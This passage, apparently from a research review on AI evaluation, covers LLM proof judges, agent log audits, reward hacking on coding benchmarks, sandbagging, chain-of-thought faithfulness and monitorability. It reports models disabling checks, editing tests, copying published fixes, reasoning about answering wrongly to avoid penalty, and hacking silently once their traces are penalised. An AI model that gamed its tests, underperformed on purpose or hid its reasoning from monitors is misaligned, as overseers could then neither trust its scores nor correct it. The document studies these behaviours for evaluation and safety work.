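The experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that the models passed. The overall pass rates were still close, at 31% for the models and 34% for the experts, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed proofs largely cancelled out, as the errors did in the dice solution. A judge can therefore estimate a pass rate well and still be unreliable on whether a particular proof is sound.

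Awarding partial marks is harder for models. When Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on the 48 olympiad solutions, none agreed with the two experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The researchers had planted subtle errors in correct, well-written solutions. Such errors are hard for a judge to spot, but models' own mistakes may look different.

Judges may also give too much credit to confident writing. According to earlier research that Guo and colleagues cite, judges tend to favour certain styles and overlook fallacies, in addition to their bias towards long answers and models of their own family. In *Proof or Bluff?*, models claimed to have solved almost every problem, including those on which they earned no points, so their confidence was almost useless for judging whether a proof was correct. The two judges that inflated scores often gave points for unjustified steps.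 A researcher could test for this bias directly by giving a judge the same faulty proof in a hesitant and a confident version and comparing the marks.

More specific instructions can help judges spot flawed solutions. Guo and colleagues gave judges a list of common errors to look for and had them check solutions one step at a time. They scored the judges by F1, which is high only if a judge finds most of the flawed solutions and rarely flags sound ones. The list raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 75.9% to 82.8%, and checking step by step then raised it only slightly, to 83.4%. QwQ-32B's score rose more, from 52.9% to 66.7% with the list and then to 74.3% with step-by-step checking.

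An imperfect judge can still be useful in training. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model only for right answers with sound derivations, it scored 8 to 9 points higher on two years of AIME problems than when they rewarded right answers alone. But a model trained this way may learn to write flawed proofs that its judge accepts, so a different grader is needed to test whether its reasoning has improved.

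## What do the action logs of AI agents reveal that pass rates hide?

The software that runs an AI agent can log every step the agent takes, including commands, web searches and file edits. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a log into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it starts, including the task, the tools and any rules. The execution is the sequence of messages, actions and results while it works. The outputs are the final submission and the grader's decision, and only the decision counts towards the pass rate.

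The table below shows one run that passes for a bad reason and one that fails for a trivial reason. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the passing run, an attempt by o4-mini at a SWE-bench Verified task, when it reviewed its own tests in 2025. The failing run follows a pattern that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found on AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks.

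| Part of the log | Run that passes | Run that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A bug report says that a check in the code fails when keys and values overlap, and suggests removing the duplicates | The benchmark says to leave the answer blank if the information can't be found; the agent's software says to return an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false" |
| Execution | The model switches off the check | The model doesn't find the information and follows the second instruction |
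| Outputs | The tests pass, and the grader marks the task as solved | The model explains in the answer field why it has no answer, and the grader treats the explanation as its answer |

o4-mini's change left the bug in place and removed the check that exposed it. The model in the failing run was right that it had no answer, but the two sets of instructions contradicted each other.

### How models get past the grader

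Switching off the check is an example of *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task as intended. The term comes from training, where models earn rewards for high scores. Benchmarks give no reward, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that models learn this behavior in training and repeat it on tests that resemble their training.

A model can write code that recognises the tests' inputs and returns the expected results, but doesn't work on any other input. It can find a stored answer in a project's history, in a leftover file or on a website. It can also alter the scoring by editing the tests or interfering with the program that checks or times its work. Unlike contamination, looking up an answer during a test works even if the benchmark came out after the model's training ended.

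In CAISI's review, successful cheating was fairly rare. Among 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests but would clearly not fix the problem, and o3 passed two after reading a later version of the project. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. On a set of hacking challenges, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves success, but none guessed correctly.

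The rate of reward hacking also depends heavily on the test. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its sets of software tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run. METR thinks the main reason is that RE-Bench let the model see the whole scoring program, though the tasks may also have been harder. The hacking doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding the user's intentions, since o3 answered "no" all ten times METR asked whether a reward-hacking plan fitted them.

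### Tasks that only cheating can pass

To measure such rates, researchers usually have to judge runs one by one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the task description. If the description asks for a function that doubles a number, a test might require it to turn 2 into 5. In "one-off" tasks, one expected result is wrong, and in "conflicting" tasks, an extra test contradicts an existing one. Models were told to stop and report faulty tests, so any model that passed had disobeyed the instructions.

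GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. These rates don't measure how much cheating inflates ordinary scores, because a model that can solve an ordinary task can pass it honestly, while these tasks can only be passed by cheating.

The method is better suited to comparing conditions. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under looser instructions, compared with 1% under the strictest. But METR had found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one of its tasks, so strict instructions don't always work. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. When models could stop and ask a person for help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the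 conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

### Two audits from 2026

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A model read the logs of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, without being told which had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent had found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the project's history. Among the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

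Luo, Luu and colleagues audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study for Scale AI, which built SWE-Bench Pro. They call a pass *unearned* if it doesn't reflect a real solution, and a *violation* only if the log also shows that the agent deliberately used an illegitimate method that affected the grade or was meant to. For example, one agent said that an article listed an artwork as number 17, although the text it had retrieved contained no list. That pass was unearned, but nothing showed that the agent was trying to fool the grader.

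These SWE-Bench Pro results compare each company's models on tasks they had passed. A task counts if any passing attempt was a violation.

| Model | Tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The newest models may have become less inclined to look for answers, but Luo and colleagues don't claim this, because the models did not all have the same access to project histories and the web. When a model stops cheating on a task it can't otherwise solve, that task also drops out of the comparison, but this explains only about 7 points of the 62-point difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks where fewer such routes to the answers were open or used, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate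 was 13% and the Claude models' rates were below 5%.

### How much does the score change?

Some evaluators count a run in which the model cheated as a failure. Counting this way, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted the same runs as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. The higher figure is mostly extrapolation, since only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

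A model that copied an answer might also have been able to work it out, so counting such runs as failures can be too harsh. To check this, Cursor removed the project histories, blocked most internet access and ran SWE-Bench Pro again.

| How Claude Opus 4.8's runs are treated | Score |
|---|---|
| Every pass counts | 87.1% |
| Retrieved fixes count as failures | about 32% |
| New runs without access to the fixes | 73.0% |

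The middle figure follows from the audit's finding that 63% of the successes were retrieved. If the model could still solve every task it had previously solved without copying, it also solved about three-quarters of the tasks on which it had copied the fix. The new runs therefore give a much better estimate of its ability than disqualifying the copied solutions does. However, the model may remember some fixes from training, and blocking the web also removes documentation that a programmer would normally use.

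Blocking access can also change rankings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 3 points with open access but lost to it by more than 4 when access was blocked. Cursor has a private benchmark to promote, but this result is more credible because it makes Cursor's own model look worse.

Blocking one route to an answer may leave another open. In one task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the fix in the project's history. Repeating the recorded trick no longer worked, but in one of seven new attempts, an agent found a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere.

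Evaluators can also look for weaknesses in a benchmark before any model exploits them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated attacker that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. This shows that the benchmarks could be exploited, but isn't evidence that models had done so. Newer benchmarks have begun to plan for such attacks. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the agent's code runs without permission to read the expected results or change the score, and some tasks use altered versions of public tests so that stored outputs no longer match.

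### Who reads the logs?

Terminal-Bench requires logs of all passing runs submitted to its 2.0 leaderboard. A model reads them, and a run that exploited a loophole, such as by finding the solution online, scores zero. Submitters can challenge the decision. One company also cheated on this leaderboard by storing encrypted solutions inside its agent.

Reading runs by hand is slow, so METR's staff used two filters to choose where to start. On RE-Bench they looked for suspiciously high scores, and on HCAST they used flags from another model. They then read every run in the three groups of RE-Bench tasks where high scores had exposed reward hacking. They found far more cases there, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. When they tried both filters on the same runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they confirmed five cases, but only two had turned up in both searches. METR's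 published rates may therefore be too low.

Models that review agents' logs do badly when they have too little information. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model given the task, the agent's log and the result, but no record of how the grader had reached it, classified only 36.4% of runs correctly, worse than a coin toss. Long tasks are also difficult to review. The models Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. In one run they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had justified the wrong behaviour as necessary for compatibility with older code.

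Luo and colleagues gave their model judges the submission and the grader's output as well, and had a second judge challenge the first. Two researchers read 39 runs and agreed on 31. The judges' final verdicts matched theirs on all 31, but the eight runs the researchers disagreed on were probably the hardest to judge.

### Marking every step

An evaluator can also mark each action separately, as graders do with the steps of a mathematical solution. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, March 2026) contains 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, such as web research and customer service. People labelled each of the 8,509 steps +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful.

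Later steps that depend on an error are also labeled −1. If an agent misreads a travel date and then searches for flights on the wrong day, both steps get −1, and so does every later step that relies on the wrong date until the agent corrects it.

Two people labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, but they could see suggested labels from three models. When other people relabelled 100 runs without suggestions, they matched the final labels 84% of the time.

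The best of 20 model judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the final labels on 81.6% of steps, close to the rate for people working without help. A judge that approved every step would have scored roughly 60%, because about that share of the steps were correct. Finding the first error in a run was harder, and Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.8% of the time.

The judges' most common error was approving too many steps. They had particular trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as correct. These can be hard to judge because a search that seems pointless may turn out to be useful ten steps later.

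Step labels alone are a poor way to rank agents. The weakest model in the study had a relatively high share of correct steps because it gave up early on hard tasks. An agent that takes two correct steps and stops scores 100%, while one that takes eight correct steps and two incorrect ones scores 80%, even if it finishes the task.

The labels are more useful when combined with the result. In one test on a web research benchmark, a judge chose among eight attempts at each question. It chose a right answer for 56.6% of questions when it used only its prediction of success, and for 64.2% when it also used step labels. The percentages imply that there were only 53 questions, so the gain was four questions.

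### What logs show about failures, rules and costs

For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used models to search a sample of the logs for particular kinds of behaviour. On AssistantBench, agents found the official answers online in eight cases. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. This doesn't prove that the obstacles caused the failures, since successful agents may have met them too.

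Kapoor and colleagues also found from the logs that the official agent software for TAU-bench Airline, a simulated customer service desk, included real test items among its worked examples. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results.

Kirgis and colleagues later used logs to check the 50 tasks in the same benchmark and judged 25 of them faulty, because of ambiguous instructions, errors in the database or grading, or official answers that broke the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The corrected figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, a method better suited to finding unfair tasks than ones that are too easy to pass.

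Logs can also show whether an agent followed the rules. Some agents in the Leaderboard study booked flights with the wrong credit card. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites research by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the right result by breaking the required procedure. Among agents with similar scores on the airline tasks, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break policy when a customer persisted. That difference would matter to an airline choosing a model, although the comparison rests on only 13 tasks.

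Agents with similar accuracy can also differ widely in cost. On one web navigation benchmark, two combinations of model and software had accuracies within two points of each other, but one cost $171 to run and the other $1,577.

### When a model knows it is being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this awareness can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

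Scores can also overstate or understate an agent's ability. In one of Cursor's runs, an agent couldn't reproduce a 2019 bug because the test machine had a newer version of the program. It inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix. Finding it could have raised the agent's score without any programming. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. A model that acted on such reasoning would look less capable than it is.

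Even without internet access, a model can detect from the task itself that it is being tested. Evaluators can remove obvious clues and compare results with and without them. A log shows that the model detected the test only if the model wrote that down, and models don't always write down what influences them.

### When is an unexpected route a fault?

A single log can contain a million tokens, and having a strong model read thousands of them several times is expensive. An evaluator with a fixed budget could spend the money on more tasks instead. Kirgis and colleagues argue that close reading usually reveals more for the money than extra runs do, because the model reads each log only a few times, whereas an agent has to process its growing record at every step. That is plausible for finding faulty tasks and shortcuts, but more tasks would be a better use of the budget for measuring a precise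 success rate on a sound benchmark.

Deciding which ways of passing are legitimate is harder. In a cybersecurity test that CAISI ran, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it overwhelmed the server with data instead. That is a failure if the test measures skill at exploiting the flaw, though a real server would be offline either way. In their audit, Luo and colleagues counted one pass as unearned because the agent had put seven working tests in a new file instead of the existing one that the grading criteria specified. METR warns that it can take expert knowledge to tell a clever optimisation from a hack.

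Some people argue that any success should count, and that evaluators should not dictate how agents work. Kirgis and colleagues respond that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere. Evaluators can avoid many of these disputes by stating the permitted sources and methods before the test, and by penalising a method only if it breaks those rules or would not work in the situations where the score is meant to predict performance.

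## Can written reasoning or internal activity show how a model reached its answer?

An agent's action log shows what it did, and its reasoning trace often appears to explain why. But a trace can be unfaithful even if every step is correct, because the model may not have used those steps to reach its answer. Researchers test faithfulness by changing the question or the trace and checking how this affects the answer.

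### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question about chemistry. Researchers ask again, adding "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and the model switches to A. Only the remark has changed, so it very probably caused the switch. If the model's written reasoning gives chemical arguments for A and never mentions the professor, it leaves out this cause.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers, for example by giving worked examples in which the correct option was always A, or by having the user suggest an answer. The models then chose the favoured option more often. A user's suggestion caused the largest drop in accuracy, about 36 percentage points.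 The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. In May 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message implying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. They counted only questions where the model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%.

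These rates make it risky to treat a missing mention as evidence that a model didn't cheat. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model used a leaked answer, and that models mention such use 25% of the time. If the trace doesn't mention the leak, the probability that the model used it falls only to 0.375/0.875, or 43%. A clear mention is much stronger evidence, because a model has little reason to say it used a leak when it didn't.

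The same team also trained models in six environments that contained a deliberate loophole. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their reasoning traces less than 2% of the time. Searching those traces for reward hacking would have missed nearly all of it.

### Editing the steps

The other standard experiment keeps the question the same and introduces an error into the model's written reasoning. Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of three for £2, and a model has to give the price of 12 pens. It writes that 12 pens make four packs, and that four packs cost £8. Researchers change the first step to say "five packs" and let the model continue from there. If it now answers £10, its answer depends on that step.

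An answer of £8 is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the trace, or it may have used it and corrected the mistake. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by cutting the trace short or replacing it with dots, but the model then has to answer from an input unlike most of its training data.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) damaged models' reasoning traces in several ways. The models often changed their answers on some tasks and rarely on others. Larger models depended less on their traces on most of the tasks, probably because they could answer more of the questions without written reasoning. A result from one task and model is therefore weak evidence of how much another model relies on its trace.

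A careless edit can also change more than the researcher intended. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose rules to prevent this. An edit may change only one claim and at most about a fifth of the step's text, and it may not hint at the new answer. The researchers must write down how they expect the answer to change before they see the result, and a symbolic checker or two independent judges must approve the edit. If fewer than two edits to a trace pass, the method gives no score. These rules would make results easier to compare, but even an edit that meets them tests only whether the written answer follows the written steps. The paper cites Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that many faithfulness tests measure this kind of consistency between outputs and can't measure the computation behind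 them.

### Is a trace useless if it omits the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omitting a hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. Many things influence an answer at once, and any short account has to leave some out, so they think much of what the hint experiment counts as unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

They first repeated the experiment with three small models and three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the right option in the examples and the suggested one in the question. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention it. The researchers then replaced each trace that left out the hint with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of the settings, and in 60% for one model with the black squares, so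 by this test the traces did affect the answer.

Their next measure, faithful@k, adapts pass@k to estimate the chance that at least one of *k* traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% at 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts hardly helped the small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with more attempts as a sign that the models could report the hint but often left it out for lack of space.

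That is weak evidence, because a model with an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each trace has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 traces. Someone who reads one trace still has only a 13% chance of seeing a mention. The measure also depends on a model judge that was poor at spotting mentions. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all the traces that mentioned it. The researchers repeated their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. In Chen and Benton's study, the traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space can't be the usual reason for the omission.

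The best part of the reply is an analysis that separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. Let *x* be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let *c* and $c_h$ be the traces the model writes for each, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

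Here is an invented example.

| Question | Trace | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 35% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 50% |

The direct effect is 25 points and the indirect effect is 40. In the last row, the model no longer has access to the hint, so only the trace can be moving its answer towards the hinted one.

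With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The metadata hint affected answers mostly directly, while the black squares affected them mostly through the trace. Unlike the small models, the larger Qwen-3-32B wrote traces that made the hinted answer less likely when it was given the metadata hint.

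This is good evidence that a trace can be part of how a model reaches its answer without mentioning what prompted the reasoning. Such a trace doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently without the professor's remark. It may be especially misleading because it contains arguments that did move the model towards A but appeared only because of the remark. An evaluator looking for a mistake in the argument can still use the trace, but one who suspects a leaked answer key needs the fact it omits.

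Both experiments also mostly use questions that a model can answer quickly. A model that needs many steps to solve a hard problem has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and the trace is the obvious place. We therefore have more reason to trust traces on hard problems than the multiple-choice results suggest, provided that the model needs to write out its steps to solve them.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

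In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's written reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, and that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. But OpenAI's researchers worried that changes in training or further scaling could weaken the method.

Eleven months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, gave more reason for that worry. It examined how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what their traces contain. The first improved as *perplexity* fell. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

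$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $w_i$ is the *i*th token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Developers spend much of their computing budget on lowering this number. The connection with silent reasoning makes sense, because predicting the next word sometimes requires working something out. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model that hasn't memorised the sentence has to identify the state first, and it has no room to write that down.

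Some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), which collects further evidence for the link, gives looped transformers as an example and cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is one. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so it can take more steps without writing anything than its number of layers would suggest. This weakens Nwadike and colleagues' argument that models have to write to reason at length.

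OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect proxies but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they improve. The newest models fit that prediction. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3's games well in the adapted setup even with its reasoning switched off, so a trace would have done little to explain its score. The UK AI Security Institute's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

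Some researchers are building models that use *latent* reasoning, in which the model passes lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of text. This takes less computation. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) extends the planted-hint experiment to such models. Because there is no reasoning text to check for the hint, the paper compares each answer with the model's answer without the hint, and uses the difference to test whether a monitor can detect reliance on the hint.

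### Tracing the computation

Anyone with access to a model's internal activity can study its computation without relying on what it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, with 30 million *features*, many of which each respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced each other and the output in a graph. Because the substitute only approximates the model, the graph is a hypothesis. To test it, they suppressed or added features in the real model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

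For the prompt about Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had therefore worked out the state as a separate step, although it also used a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Both routes give the right answer, so checking the answer against a key couldn't have distinguished them.

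The study's arithmetic example compares how the model added two numbers with how it said it added them. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations at once. One estimated the total at around 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate of 88 to 97 leaves only 95.

When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had probably learned to explain sums from people's written explanations and learned to do sums separately, by predicting the answers, and nothing in training required its explanations to match its calculations.

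Knowing which method a model uses could help testers predict its errors and choose which sums to try. For example, 32 + 54 requires no carrying, so someone using the school method can't get the tens wrong by forgetting a carry. A model that relies on an estimate could still answer 76 or 96 if the estimate was slightly off.

This example is limited evidence about reasoning traces, though, because the model gave its explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, it might have used those written digits to reach 95. In another of the study's examples, which resembles a planted hint, the model wrote its reasoning before the answer. A user asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned having got 4. The model couldn't compute that cosine internally. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 was 4, but its internal activity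 showed that it had started from the user's 4 and worked backwards to 0.8. A comment on Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, compares this to how the model wrote rhymes, choosing the last word of a line first and then writing towards it.

Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by rotating these points. For example, if the last digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The rest of the helix represents the number's overall size.

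### How much can internal analysis cover?

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method doesn't explain the model's attention patterns, which move information between words. The researchers also chose to publish the cases that worked. They say these cases prove that certain mechanisms exist but don't guarantee that the model uses them elsewhere. For instance, they found signs of planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined.

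The amount of work the method requires is also a problem for benchmarks. Each graph covers a model's choice of one token after a particular prompt. If a test has 500 questions and the model writes 10,000 tokens for each, there are five million choices to explain. For the leading models, outsiders would also have to rely on the developer's account of the results.

Measuring patterns across many prompts takes less work, but when Mondorf and colleagues compared ARC puzzles this way, they couldn't show whether the model used those patterns. Swapping Texas for California is more convincing because it changed the answer.

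In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely, which had proved difficult. The team now wants results that help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change in Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

Translating internal activity into text is one approach that has worked better for Anthropic. Instead of tracing every connection, a tool describes in words what the model seems to be representing at some point in the computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool of this general kind, the J++ lens, which lists concepts represented at a model's intermediate layers. Given the prompt about Dallas, a good tool would show "Texas" before the model had written anything. In preliminary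 tests, the J++ lens found such intermediate results more reliably than an earlier version.

Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Like a written trace, a translation can be fluent but wrong, so researchers have to test it in the same way. If a tool translates part of the activity as "Texas", replacing that part with its equivalent for California should change the answer.

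A rough reading of every run may be more useful for evaluating a benchmark result than a detailed graph of one run. It could flag runs in which a model seems to recognise a test item or plans to fool the grader, and people could then examine those runs more closely.

### Can process measures be gamed as well?

A developer who finds reward hacking in a model's reasoning traces may be tempted to penalise it in training. Suppose a model earns one point if its code passes the tests and another if a judge approves its trace. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, a hack always passes, and the judge rejects any trace that mentions a hack.

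| What the model does | Points for the tests | Points for the trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Hacks and mentions it | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Hacks without mentioning it | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

If the developer awards no point for the trace, a hack earns the same reward whether or not the trace mentions it, so training doesn't push the model to stop mentioning hacks. Adding the point makes an honest attempt earn more than an open hack, as the developer intended, but a silent hack earns more than either. Whether a real model learns to hack silently depends on which behaviour it happens to try during training.

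Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the traces had come under this kind of pressure. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. In a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure is the likely cause.

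Anyone who measured hacking by counting suspicious words in that run would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse. Goodhart's law applies here as it does to benchmark scores, but training that rewards clean-looking traces also removes evidence that might have shown a reader how the model gamed its tests. People may then trust the model more because its traces look clean.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* explains that even training that doesn't target cheating, such as training traces to be shorter, more readable or more consistent in style, could separate them from the reasoning behind the answer. OpenAI has committed not to apply such direct pressure to the traces of its frontier reasoning models, but it later found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase models' control over their traces.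 A model that can change its trace on request could, in principle, leave out whatever would alarm a reader. Developers need to measure this control before release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any other model tested so far, but nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

Training on traces can make them more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a trace for how much information it contains about the model's eventual output. It uses no labels for bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't give the model a particular monitor to evade. The method largely restored the usefulness of traces in models damaged by earlier training, which in some cases had used a monitor to penalise them. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of undamaged models on three safety benchmarks.

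This is a counterexample to the idea that developers should never train on traces. But a trace can predict an output very well and still omit its cause. In the hint experiment, a trace full of arguments for A predicts the answer A perfectly without mentioning the professor. Similarly, Wang, Guo and colleagues found that rewarding correct mathematical steps can make models better at mathematics, but this improvement doesn't show whether a model used the steps it wrote.

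Measures of internal activity could fail in the same way. If a developer penalises a model whenever a detector finds signs of deception in its activity, the model may become less deceptive, or it may start representing deception in a form the detector misses. Choosing whichever of ten versions of a model sets off the detector least often applies the same pressure more weakly, since the detector may work worst on that version.

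A developer can use some process measures during training and keep others out of both training and model selection, just as a developer can choose a model on one set of benchmark questions and report its score on another. If the measures used in training improve and the held-out measures don't, the model has probably learned to satisfy the measures it was trained on. This works only if the developer doesn't use the held-out measures to fix the problems they reveal, and outsiders can't tell from the published results whether the developer has done so.
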